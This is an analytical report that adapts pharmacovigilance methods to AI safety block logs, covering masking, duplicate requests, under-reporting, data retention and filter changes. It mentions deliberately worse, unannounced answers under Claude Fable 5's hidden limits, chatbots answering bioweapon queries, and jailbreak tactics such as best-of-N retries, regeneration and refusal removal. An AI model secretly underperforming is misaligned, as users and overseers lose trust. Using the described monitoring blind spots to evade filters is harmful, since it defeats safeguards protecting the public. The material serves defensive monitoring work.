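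Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *A Conceptual Approach to the Masking Effect of Measures of Disproportionality*, introduced a masking ratio to measure this. It is the PRR without the masking source divided by the PRR with it, and it can be written as

masking ratio = (1 + m / c) ÷ (1 + M / R)

Here *m* is the number of toxin blocks from the masking source and *M* is the total number of its blocks. Among the remaining blocks outside model A, *c* is the number about toxins and *R* is the total. For the campaign, this gives (1 + 3,000/160) ÷ (1 + 3,000/38,000), or about 18.3.

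When the masking source is a small part of the whole database, the second bracket is close to 1, and the masking ratio is roughly 1 / (1 − *x*), where *x* is the source's share of the reaction's reports in the comparison group. A source with 10% of the reports raises the expected count by about 11%, one with half the reports doubles it, and one with 90% multiplies it by ten. For statins, with a share of 43%, the formula gives a ratio of about 1.75. Removing the statin reports at the end of 2024 changed the counts for venlafaxine from 274 observed and 71 expected to 255 observed and 36 expected, which is an actual masking ratio of about 1.8.

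If the campaign targeted model A itself, the model's PRR for toxins would jump to 144, which would be easy to notice, but its other problems would be harder to see. Say phishing made up 100 of model A's 2,000 blocks, or 5%, compared with 2% on other models. With 3,000 more toxin blocks, phishing's share would drop to 2% and its PRR would fall from 2.5 to 1.

Blocks per million requests are less vulnerable to masking. Model A's toxin rate stays at 2 per million whatever happens on the other models, so the developer can still compare it with last quarter's. But comparing models by this rate still fails, because the campaign raises the other models' rate from 2 to 39.5 per million. Removing the campaign from the data also makes the PRR misleading again, since model A never had more toxin blocks per request than the other models.

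### How often removal reveals something useful

Slight masking is very common. In *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014) studied almost 50,000 combinations in databases held by the European Union and the drug company Pfizer. Another product masked about 60% of the combinations in the European database to some degree, and 84% in Pfizer's. They found important masking in only 0.003% of combinations, or about one or two in 50,000. Yet when they removed the strongest masking product, 974 new signals appeared in the European data, some of them true. Most of the 974 had presumably been just below the threshold, where a small increase is enough to produce a signal.

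One of these small increases was in a signal for fusafungine, an antibiotic spray. The masking ratio was only 1.04, which can raise a PRR of 1.93 to just over 2. Five years after the analysis, European regulators revoked the marketing authorisations for fusafungine sprays because of a risk that involved the same signal.

Wang and colleagues found a smaller benefit from removal. They used US reports from 2001 to 2005 on 63 reactions, which gave 8,719 signals before any removal. They chose which drugs to remove using several rules based on how strongly and unexpectedly each drug was linked to the reaction. Depending on the rule, 38 to 156 new signals appeared, an increase of 0.43% to 1.8%. Many of the original signals disappeared, perhaps because one report can list several drugs, so deleting a drug's reports also deletes evidence about others. The researchers could check outside evidence for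 only a small number of the new signals. Two had some support as real side effects, but none had strong support.

Juhlin, Ye and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier removal to uncover patterns in adverse drug reaction surveillance*, also found a small overall gain but a large one for certain serious reactions. Their program removed outliers, meaning combinations with extreme reporting rates, from the World Health Organization's database and a regional collection from Shanghai, and repeated the analysis. The total number of signals rose by 3%. The number for the serious reactions, including heart attack, rhabdomyolysis and low blood sugar, rose by 25–50%, and signals appeared one to two years earlier.

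Pariente, Didailler and colleagues (2010) had reached a similar conclusion in *A potential competition bias in the detection of safety signals*. They calculated that for a hypothetical new drug with 50 reports, nine would have to mention bleeding before the PRR flagged it. After they removed the drugs already known to cause bleeding, four were enough. The number for stroke fell from five to three, but it barely changed for headache, hepatitis and three other reactions.

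The best evidence on whether the revealed signals are useful comes from Pariente, Avillach and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of competition bias in safety signal generation*. They took French reports from 1986 to 2001, chose six reactions, and removed the drugs known to be strongly linked to each. This revealed 22 potential signals, of which 12 were already documented by the end of 2001. Later research confirmed three of the other ten: isotretinoin with bleeding in the stomach or gullet, methylprednisolone with stroke or bleeding in the brain, and milnacipran with migraine. Three in 22 is a modest yield, but reviewing 22 combinations takes little work.

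Wang and colleagues conclude that routine searches for masking are not justified in large databases, and that analysts should look for it when they have prior knowledge or can see an obvious imbalance. That seems right for drugs but is less reassuring for a block log, because Wang and colleagues attribute the small effect of masking largely to the size and diversity of the US database, and a developer may have only five or six models. Bai, Douros and Gravel note that masking is often limited but can matter in restricted comparisons, such as one between drugs for the same condition. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, methylphenidate made up 51.3% of the comparison pool. Signals for the other drugs became 4.8 times stronger when the researchers compared them directly with methylphenidate instead.

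A flood can create signals as well as hide them. Reports on COVID-19 vaccines made up more than 10% of the World Health Organization's database by July 2022. Adjaï, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 campaign on disproportionality indicator*, recalculated the IC for 21 reactions without those reports. Most of the reactions known to be related to the vaccines gained signals, as expected from masking, but most of the unrelated reactions lost signals. The vaccine reports had enlarged the database without adding many reports of the unrelated reactions, which lowered the expected counts of those reactions for every other drug. Fusaroli and colleagues call this background dilution. The same effect would occur in the toxin table if other models had 38,000 extra malware blocks, which would double model A's toxin PRR from 4.75 to 9.5.

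### Removing a flood without inventing signals

In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for drugs that cause bone tissue to die and had to account for a flood of reports from lawsuits. The HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil was named in 7,027 US reports, and lawyers had filed 84.5% of them. The drug's reporting odds ratio (ROR) was 158 in all reports and 6.3 in those from health professionals.

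The researchers also calculated the ROR for 34 control drugs with no plausible link to bone death. Their values should have been near 1, but all were lower, with a median of 0.16. Removing the dominant drugs, in stages fixed beforehand, raised the other estimates about 2.35-fold. That would put the typical control at about 0.38, so the removal corrected only part of the distortion. Still, a developer could use a similar check with little effort. If nearly every model has a PRR far below 1 for the same category, one source probably dominates that category.

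For a block log, an unmasking procedure could go as follows.

1. Before calculating any ratios, write down a rule for what to remove, such as any source that accounts for more than half of a category's blocks. *A Method for the Minimization of Competition Bias in Signal Detection* (2016) similarly selects drugs by their share of a reaction's reports, and groups related drugs together first.
2. Calculate every ratio on the full log and save the results.
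3. Remove all of the source's blocks, including those in other categories. In the example from Wang and colleagues, removing only drug B's reports of the reaction would give a ratio of 2.44 instead of 2.39, because it makes the reaction look rarer among the remaining reports than it is.
4. Recalculate, and list the signals that disappeared as well as those that appeared.
5. Apply a stricter threshold to signals that exist only after the removal. Fusaroli and colleagues suggest a 99% interval in place of the usual 95% when analysts run several versions of an analysis.
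6. Have reviewers read the conversations behind the signals without knowing whether each one came from the full or the reduced log.
7. Pass the removed blocks to the people who investigate misuse. A campaign of 3,000 toxin requests may well be the most serious thing in the log.

The sixth step adapts a recommendation that Maignen and colleagues made in 2017 for studies of unmasking. They also warned that an analyst can keep running the method until it produces the expected answer. At the time, nobody had systematically measured how many of the signals it reveals are false.

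If an analyst removes every model with a larger toxin share than model A, model A's PRR has to be above 1, because only models with smaller or equal shares remain. The analyst could defend each removal separately and still have chosen the result. Wang and colleagues tested every drug in a subset of their data to find the most influential ones, and this revealed up to ten times as many signals as their fixed rules did. Some of the extra signals may be real, but a search that broad also creates many more opportunities for signals to arise by chance. A developer should therefore record the removals that revealed no signals.

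### What could flood a block log

All of these studies measured masking in drug reports. The same arithmetic applies to blocked outputs, but we inferred what floods a block log, and how often, from how the logs work.

Automated accounts are the most obvious possible source of a flood. The closest documented parallel is a cluster of reports on the chemotherapy drug docetaxel. Fusaroli and colleagues found 886 reports linking the drug to anhedonia, the loss of the ability to feel pleasure, when 101 were expected. Of these, 95% listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, emotional distress and pain. That combination occurs only six other times in the database, and the reports probably came from a single court case. Without the cluster, there were 67 reports, fewer than the expected 97. A script that inserts the names of different toxins into one template would leave a similar pattern.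 Someone could also flood a category on purpose to hide a smaller operation, although the flood would attract attention.

Authorised safety testing may produce just as many blocks. Testers send large numbers of harmful requests, often to the newest model and in the most serious categories, where a developer most needs to see real misuse. These blocks are the easiest to filter out, provided the developer labels the testers' accounts in advance and copies the label into the log. The same is true of any test requests the developer plants to measure its own detection.

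Each user who retries after a block adds only a few log entries, but a frustrating false alarm can make many users retry at once.

An overactive filter is harder to deal with because there is no source to remove. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the toxin filter begins to block ordinary chemistry homework and adds 3,000 false alarms across all the models in proportion to their traffic. Model A receives 600 of them, and its PRR is now 3.9. That is close enough to the original 4.75 that the ratio doesn't reveal the problem, even though at least 94% of the model's toxin blocks are false alarms. Merging repeated requests would hardly reduce the number of blocks, because they come from thousands of separate, honest users. The developer would have to read a sample of the blocks to find out what happened.

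### Requests, accounts or campaigns

Repeated entries cause problems in drug databases too. A patient, a doctor and two manufacturers may all report the same case to a regulator, and each version can become a separate entry. *‘Extreme Duplication’ in the US FDA Adverse Events Reporting System Database* (Hauben, Reich and colleagues, 2007) describes a large signal that arose because most reports of the drug-event combination were duplicates. Duplicates can also hide a signal by inflating the background it is compared against, as Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*.

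Finding duplicates is difficult because they seldom match exactly. Janiczak and colleagues, most of whom work at the FDA, examined 2,297 reports by hand and found 901 duplicates in 237 sets. In only 16% of the sets, the reports agreed on all seven fields, such as age, sex and coded reaction. Comparing the free-text narratives worked better. At one similarity threshold, this method caught 96% of duplicate pairs and wrongly matched 6% of other pairs. But among reports from the same safety review, a slightly higher threshold caught 92% of duplicate pairs and wrongly matched 30% of the others. Blocked toxin requests also share a subject, so a developer would face this harder task.

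*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a new method for finding duplicate reports in the World Health Organization's database. The program compares two reports only if they share a drug and a broad type of reaction, then scores how well their details match. A match on a rare drug raises the score more than a match on paracetamol, and mismatches lower it. A classifier trained on known duplicates uses this information to identify likely duplicates. For drug reports, 54% of the pairs it identified were true duplicates, compared with 41% for an earlier method, and it found between 40% and 86% of the known duplicates, depending on the test set.

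Barrett and colleagues say that reports on vaccines need particular care because mass vaccination produces many similar reports about different people. Something similar could happen with AI when a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards circulates on a forum. Thousands of people might paste the same text, and a program that merged their attempts into one campaign would hide how far the prompt had spread. Identical wording is therefore weak evidence of a single operator unless other details match, such as when the accounts were created or how their owners paid.

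What we count can determine whether model A's signal is still detectable. Suppose the 3,000 campaign blocks came from 60 accounts run by one operator, and the rest of the log has three accounts for every four blocks. The second row below counts each account once per category. The third row does the same but treats the 60 accounts as one.

| What the analyst counts (all figures invented) | Model A: toxins / all | Other models: toxins / all | PRR |
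|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 40 / 2,000 | 3,160 / 41,000 | 0.26 |
| Accounts | 30 / 1,500 | 180 / 28,560 | 3.17 |
| Accounts, with the campaign merged | 30 / 1,500 | 121 / 28,501 | 4.71 |

Counting accounts is a sensible default because it removes most of the masking without requiring the developer to judge who is working with whom. It fails if the operator spreads the requests over 3,000 accounts, which would bring the PRR down to 0.20. Only the merged count would still show the signal, and it requires the developer to have linked the accounts correctly.

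Where one account serves a whole company, the developer should count the individual users instead, if the company passes on identifiers for them.

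## Under-reporting: harmful requests that never reach the log

Events missing from the log are harder to correct for than repeated blocks, which an analyst can find in the log and merge or remove. Drug safety researchers call the problem of missing events under-reporting. They measure it by searching medical records intensively for drug reactions and then checking how many also reached the safety database.

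*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of adverse reactions never reached a reporting system, and in the middle half of the studies the figure ranged from 82% to 98%. At 82%, the true number of reactions is between five and six times the number reported, and at 98% it is 50 times. So there is no standard factor for turning reports into an estimate of real cases.

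The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report severe drug reactions more reliably than others. In general practice, a median of 95% of all reactions and 80% of the more serious ones went unreported. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had their reactions reported.

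*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why health professionals don't report them. It sorted the reasons using Inman's 1976 list of "seven deadly sins". Ignorance, which includes the belief that only serious reactions need reporting, came up in 86% of the studies, lethargy in 85%, and fear of a lawsuit in 29%. On average, 38% of respondents gave ignorance as a reason and 33% gave lethargy. None of the studies described the people who didn't answer the survey, who may well be the same people who don't send in reports.

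Some professionals don't report adverse drug reactions because, as far as they know, they have never seen one. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 55 of 132 respondents had never reported a reaction, and 43 of those 55 said they would have if they had ever suspected one. Some had perhaps never seen a reaction, but others had probably failed to recognise one. Patients can report too, but many did not know about the reporting systems or found them confusing, according to a review of 21 studies described in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*.

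Like a person, an automatic filter can fail to recognise a harmful request, but lethargy and fear of lawsuits don't affect it. A single classifier that fails to recognise a certain disguise may miss every request that uses it.

A harmful request can also be missing from the records a developer examines because nobody stored the traffic or because the user went to another service.

### Requests that the filter passes

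The best-known example of harmful requests getting answers comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates to 25 July 2026. The Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT about making poisons and biological weapons, starting in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries were about poisons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

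The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could hinder health researchers. OpenAI banned the users. It told the Journal that its models are designed to refuse harmful requests and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

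A block log doesn't record requests that the model answers in full, so OpenAI must have found these conversations another way, perhaps through the later scans that its *GPT-5 System Card* describes. "Hundreds" includes only the conversations that somebody noticed, and the true number could be much higher.

The figure is also a poor measure of how well the filters worked, because there is no count of similar requests that they blocked. In a hypothetical case with 300 answered requests, the filters would have missed about 1% if they had blocked another 30,000, but half if they had blocked only another 300.

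OpenAI's reasoning monitor missed 16% of the dangerous content in the difficult examples in the company's own tests, but this figure isn't directly comparable to the 94% under-reporting rate that Hazell and Shakir found for drug reactions. The drug researchers searched records for any reaction, while OpenAI's test used examples that somebody had already recognised as dangerous. A kind of misuse that nobody had thought of would be missing from both the test and the log. To get a figure comparable to the 94%, a developer would have to review a random sample of the traffic its filters let through.

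Some harmful requests would get past any reasonable filter. Pearl mentions a New York Times report that members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl points out that a good book on the subject would probably have helped them just as much. A filter that blocked such questions would mostly affect ordinary motorcyclists. If the report is accurate, the conversation contributed to real violence but probably wouldn't appear in a block log.

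### Traffic that nobody stores

When a filter misses a request but the developer has stored the text, a reviewer or a better classifier can still find it later. This isn't possible under a zero data retention agreement, because the developer doesn't keep the text. These agreements cover some business customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's agreements have never covered consumer plans.

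Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default for its most capable models on June 9, 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, including for customers who reach the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The document gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, each of which may look unremarkable alone, in the hope that one will work. By default no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

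In August, OpenAI took the opposite position from Anthropic, stating that it could serve its most advanced models safely without keeping business customers' data (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that its existing checks for these customers looked at each interaction separately, and previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, but not the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it. However, OpenAI does keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report.

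Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of that data and send alerts directly to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to Claude Fable 5.2, the rollout was to begin in fall 2026. Until the system is ready, some eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention.

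| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider; deleted after 30 days unless flagged or legally required | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's temporary zero retention | Normally not stored | Normally nobody at Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | The customer's own staff |
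| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | The customer, who may share it with OpenAI |

The filters stay on under all of these arrangements. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check zero-retention traffic, and Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results even when it does not keep the text. The developer can therefore still count blocks, but without the text it can't check whether a block was a false alarm, cluster the texts to look for a new kind of misuse, or run an improved classifier on last month's requests.

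The 30-day rule causes a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic deletes unflagged text after 30 days and may keep flagged text for longer, so the text that remains after a month is mostly text the safeguards had already caught. Suppose users begin sharing a new way around the filter on March 1 and Anthropic learns of it on April 15. Anthropic could search for it in traffic from the second half of March onward, but the unflagged traffic from the first two weeks would be gone.

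When alerts go to the customer, the customer must decide whether to tell the developer, much as a doctor decides whether to report a suspected drug reaction. Some of Inman's sins then apply again. A bank that discovers that an employee, or a thief with stolen credentials, has been using Claude for an attack has legal and commercial reasons to handle the matter quietly. Anthropic says that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many accounts, and if those accounts belong to ten companies, each might see only a minor alert. OpenAI's design is better in this respect because OpenAI itself receives the category and severity of each alert, so it would at least see that ten customers had similar alerts in the same week.

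The missing text is also concentrated in certain industries. Anthropic developed its system with customers in finance, healthcare, law and the public sector, among others. A developer that studies only the conversations it can read will know less about misuse in these sectors than about misuse by consumers.

### The same prompt, refused and answered

Language model outputs are partly random, so the same request can get a refusal one day and an answer the next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness as a natural experiment to measure how a refusal affects what users do next.

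The study covers 15 models in two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Kireyev kept conversations whose first message had at least a slight score for risky content on a moderation tool. An AI judge labelled each first reply as a refusal or not, and the outcome was whether the user sent another message in the same conversation. People who send risky prompts are more likely to leave regardless of the reply, so comparing all refused users with all answered users would be misleading. Kireyev therefore compared conversations with very similar prompts, and also used a statistical model that adjusts for the prompt's content and risk score. For one older model, Koala-13b, this adjustment reduced the apparent effect of a refusal from 21 percentage points to 3.

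One prompt, a request for an odd episode of a Disney cartoon series, appeared word for word in ten conversations with the same version of GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused nine times and answered once.

Four models appeared in two samples each, so there were 19 combinations of model and sample. Thirteen had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those, a refusal lowered the chance that the user continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. In the other six, refusals had no clear effect.

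One of those six, GPT-3.5 Turbo on a sample of risky prompts, had an estimate of +8 points, with an interval from −6 to 22. Its users were unusually persistent. After a refusal, 78% of the messages they wrote repeated or escalated the request. Jailbreak tactics appeared in 17.3% of the messages after a refusal, compared with 4.6% after an answer. Empty messages made up 41% of the follow-ups. These made the model generate a new reply, which often contained the content it had just refused.

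The models are old, the conversations are in English, and both websites attracted enthusiasts and testers, so the percentages may not apply to current products. Kireyev also measured only whether people continued the same conversation. Someone who left might have pasted the same prompt into a new conversation. In the three largest WildChat samples, 77–84% of the matched pairs came from a single internet address, so people often did this.

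Still, the study supports two inferences about block logs. The first is that each entry had some probability of being recorded. For the cartoon prompt, that probability was about 0.9 if a program labels refusals and adds them to the log. If a user sends a harmful prompt with a 0.9 chance of refusal and keeps trying, and each try is independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in *k* tries is

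1 − 0.9ᵏ

If each try independently has a 10% chance of being answered, the chance of getting at least one answer passes 50% at the seventh try. On average, nine refusals come before the first answer, so the log would contain the nine failed attempts but not the successful one. A reviewer who finds a run of refusals that ends abruptly should therefore read the next reply, if it was stored.

The second inference is that blocking a request changes how many requests follow. Suppose 100 people make one harmful request each on two models, and both models refuse every time. On the first model, everyone gives up, and the log gains 100 entries. On the second, each person tries three more times, and the log gains 400 entries, although the same number of people are seeking harm. Counting accounts instead of requests removes this difference, but the log still misses the different harmful requests that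 some users would have made if they hadn't left.

### When missing entries cancel out

Under-reporting does not always distort a comparison, because some of the missing entries can cancel out of the ratio.

For the toxin table, let *n* be the true number of harmful requests in each cell and *p* the chance that one of them enters the log. The first subscript is 1 for model A and 2 for the other models. The second is 1 for toxins and 2 for all other categories. Ignoring false alarms, the expected counts are

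a = n₁₁p₁₁,  b = n₁₂p₁₂,  c = n₂₁p₂₁,  d = n₂₂p₂₂

and the reporting odds ratio (ROR) is

ad / bc = (n₁₁n₂₂ / n₁₂n₂₁) × (p₁₁p₂₂ / p₁₂p₂₁)

The first fraction is the true odds ratio. The second is the distortion from missing entries. Now suppose that each *p* is a model factor *m* multiplied by a category factor *k*, so that p₁₁ = m₁k₁, p₁₂ = m₁k₂, and so on. The distortion becomes

(m₁k₁ × m₂k₂) / (m₁k₂ × m₂k₁) = 1

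Every factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the ROR is the same however many requests are missing. The table below applies this to the invented toxin counts.

| What goes missing (all figures invented) | Model A: toxins / others | Other models: toxins / others | ROR | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 40 / 1,960 | 160 / 37,840 | 4.83 | 4.75 |
| Half of everything on model A | 20 / 980 | 160 / 37,840 | 4.83 | 4.75 |
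| Half of the toxin requests on every model | 20 / 1,960 | 80 / 37,840 | 4.83 | 4.79 |
| Half of the toxin requests on model A only | 20 / 1,960 | 160 / 37,840 | 2.41 | 2.40 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) changes slightly in the third row because it uses shares of all blocks, and losing toxin blocks changes the totals. Missing entries also reduce precision, even when their effects on the ratio cancel out. In the second row, the 95% interval for the ROR widens from 3.4–6.8 to 3.0–7.7.

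In drug safety, some known reporting habits split into separate factors in this way. If doctors report twice as often on new drugs, whatever the reaction, that is a drug factor. If they report serious reactions more often than mild ones, whatever the drug, that is a reaction factor. Publicity about one drug causing one reaction is neither, because it raises reporting only for that drug and reaction together.

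AI developers create such exceptions on purpose, by adding safeguards for one kind of misuse to one model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Fable's log could therefore have a higher proportion of biology blocks than Mythos's even if users sent both models identical requests. Later changes to Fable's filter thresholds would cause the same problem in comparisons between months.

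*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to handle differences in reporting rates that do not cancel. The paper uses databases of reported harm from a system, such as a lending algorithm, to identify groups that suffer more harm than average. If a group's share of the reports is β times its share of the population, and its members report harm at most *b* times as readily as the average person, then its true risk is at least β/*b* times the average. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the group's risk is at least 40% above average.

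The same reasoning works for the toxin table. With an ROR of 4.83 and a distortion of at most 2, the true odds ratio is at least 2.41. For missing entries alone to explain the signal, the distortion would have to be 4.83. That is, the filter's advantage in catching toxin requests over other requests would have to be almost five times as large on model A as on the other models. An engineer who knows how the filters work can often judge whether that is plausible, but can't determine *b* from the log alone.

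### Estimating the miss rate from repeated entries

Cities face a similar problem with complaints about fallen trees and potholes. A neighbourhood that sends in few complaints may have few problems, or its residents may rarely report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) shows how to separate these explanations using duplicate reports, which analysts usually discard.

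The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there. The researchers then count how many more people report it before the city inspects it, or before a fixed period ends. Dividing the later reports by the time watched, over many similar incidents, gives the reporting rate:

λ = total later reports / total time watched

If reports arrive independently at this rate, the average wait for the first one is 1/λ, and the chance that nobody reports an incident lasting time *T* is e^(−λT). For instance, suppose 40 fallen trees produced 60 later reports over a combined 600 days (invented figures). Then λ would be 0.1 a day, the average wait would be ten days, and about 14% of trees lying on the ground for 20 days would never enter the database.

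The count has to exclude the first report of each incident. Every incident in the database has at least one report, so including it would overstate how readily residents report incidents. Liu and colleagues prove that without duplicate reports, the data they use is not enough to separate how often incidents occur from how often people report them.

The researchers applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York. The estimated wait for the first report of a hazardous tree was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers or sidewalks, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. More urgent problems also had higher reporting rates in Chicago, as one would expect if the method works. The researchers also checked their estimates using storms, because they knew roughly when those trees had fallen.

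In a block log, a misuse campaign could be treated as the incident and its repeated blocks as the duplicate reports. But Liu and colleagues' method cannot be applied this directly, because it relies on reports from separate people. They removed repeat calls from the same person, and all of one operator's blocks are repeat calls. They also warn that the method does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in an apartment, where the people who might report are likely to talk to each other. A filter that stopped 30 of 33 requests would leave the same log as one that stopped 30 of 300.

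If the developer has stored the traffic, though, it can likewise use an account's first block only to establish that something is happening. Reviewers then read the account's later requests, decide which are harmful, and calculate the share that the filter stopped. Suppose many accounts each send two harmful requests, and the filter stops half of all requests at random. A quarter of the accounts have no blocks, so nobody reviews them. Among the rest, the filter has stopped two-thirds of the requests, which overstates its true rate of one half. Counting only the requests after each account's first block gives the correct rate.

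The estimate will be less accurate for real campaigns. A user whose request has just been blocked may disguise the next one, so the estimate describes requests from people who know that a filter is there. A campaign with a disguise that always works also has no first block. The city model assumes that similar incidents have similar reporting rates, but some campaigns may go undetected because the filter has almost no chance of stopping them. The estimate would be reasonable for clumsy campaigns but probably far too optimistic for skilled ones.

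When a jailbreak prompt spreads through a public forum, thousands of people who don't know each other may try it. But if they all paste the same text, a filter that reads only the request will probably give them all the same result, so their attempts would add little information about how often it misses other harmful requests. Repeated attempts are a more promising way to estimate how often an output filter misses harmful content, because the model's replies vary from one attempt to the next.

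### Users who adapt or leave

Reporting habits for drug reactions change, for example after publicity, but García-Abeijon and colleagues found much the same reasons for under-reporting as in their 2009 review. The reactions themselves also do not adapt to avoid detection, so a sudden rise in reports of one reaction to one drug is worth investigating even if doctors miss most cases.

People who want something that a filter blocks have a reason to find out what the filter misses. OpenAI says that checks on single interactions can miss patterns such as repeated probing of safeguards, coordination across accounts, and threats disguised as routine research. Kireyev's persistent group used more jailbreak tactics after refusals, which is direct evidence that these users adapted, although many of them wanted only role-play or crude fiction.

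Suppose users make 1,000 harmful requests each month, and the filter stops 80% of them (all figures invented). The log gains 800 entries a month. Then a rewording spreads that the filter stops only 10% of the time, and half of the 1,000 requests use it. The log now gains 400 + 50 = 450 entries a month, a fall of 44%, while the number of requests that get through rises from 200 to 550. Someone looking only at the log might conclude that the safeguards had discouraged misuse.

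The cancellation argument does not apply when users adapt to the filter. They are most likely to adapt where they care most about the answer, and a new trick may work against only one model's filter for one category. That lowers a single *p* in the table and pulls the ROR down, as when model A lost half of its toxin blocks. The ROR is therefore least reliable for determined attackers, whom the developer most wants to find.

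Users can also take harmful requests to another model, where the original company can't log them. Pearl describes techniques for removing refusal behaviour from open-weight models, which anyone with a sufficiently powerful computer can run. Nobody keeps a block log for a model on someone's own machine. The Decoder mentions a study that found terrorist groups using every major chatbot and jailbreaking them when necessary. Someone who uses several services might be blocked by one and get an answer from another, and the first company's log would show an apparently successful block.

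## Claude Fable 5: block counts when the filter itself changes

Block counts also change when the developer adjusts the filter. Anthropic did this at least five times between June and November 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and its successors. The adjustments were so large that month-to-month changes in block counts would mostly have reflected changes to the filter.

### From launch to Fable 5.2

Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When they block a request, Anthropic's apps usually fall back to a less capable Opus model and tell the user. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch.

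| Date (2026) | What Anthropic changed | Expected effect on the block log |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked | Many harmless biology questions |
| June 10–11 | Announced that hidden limits on AI-development requests would become visible fallbacks | A new category of fallbacks |
| June 12 | Suspended the model | No new entries |
| July 1 | Restored it with a new cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests |
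| August 6–7 | Replaced the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| Between August and November | Released Fable 5.1, which may search for software vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks per coding session |
| November 9 | Released Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Under the hidden limits, Fable gave deliberately worse answers to requests for help building frontier language models, without notifying the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage", and Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access to his tools in this way.

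Anthropic apologised and said that these requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. That is plausible, but users cannot complain about a false alarm they never see, so the developer loses one of its main ways of finding mistakes. The switch to a visible policy would also have raised the count of logged fallbacks for AI development from zero, even if users sent the same requests.

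On June 12, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the new classifier added when the model returned. The classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In a chart of monthly blocks, the June count would cover about four days, and the July count would come from a stricter filter.

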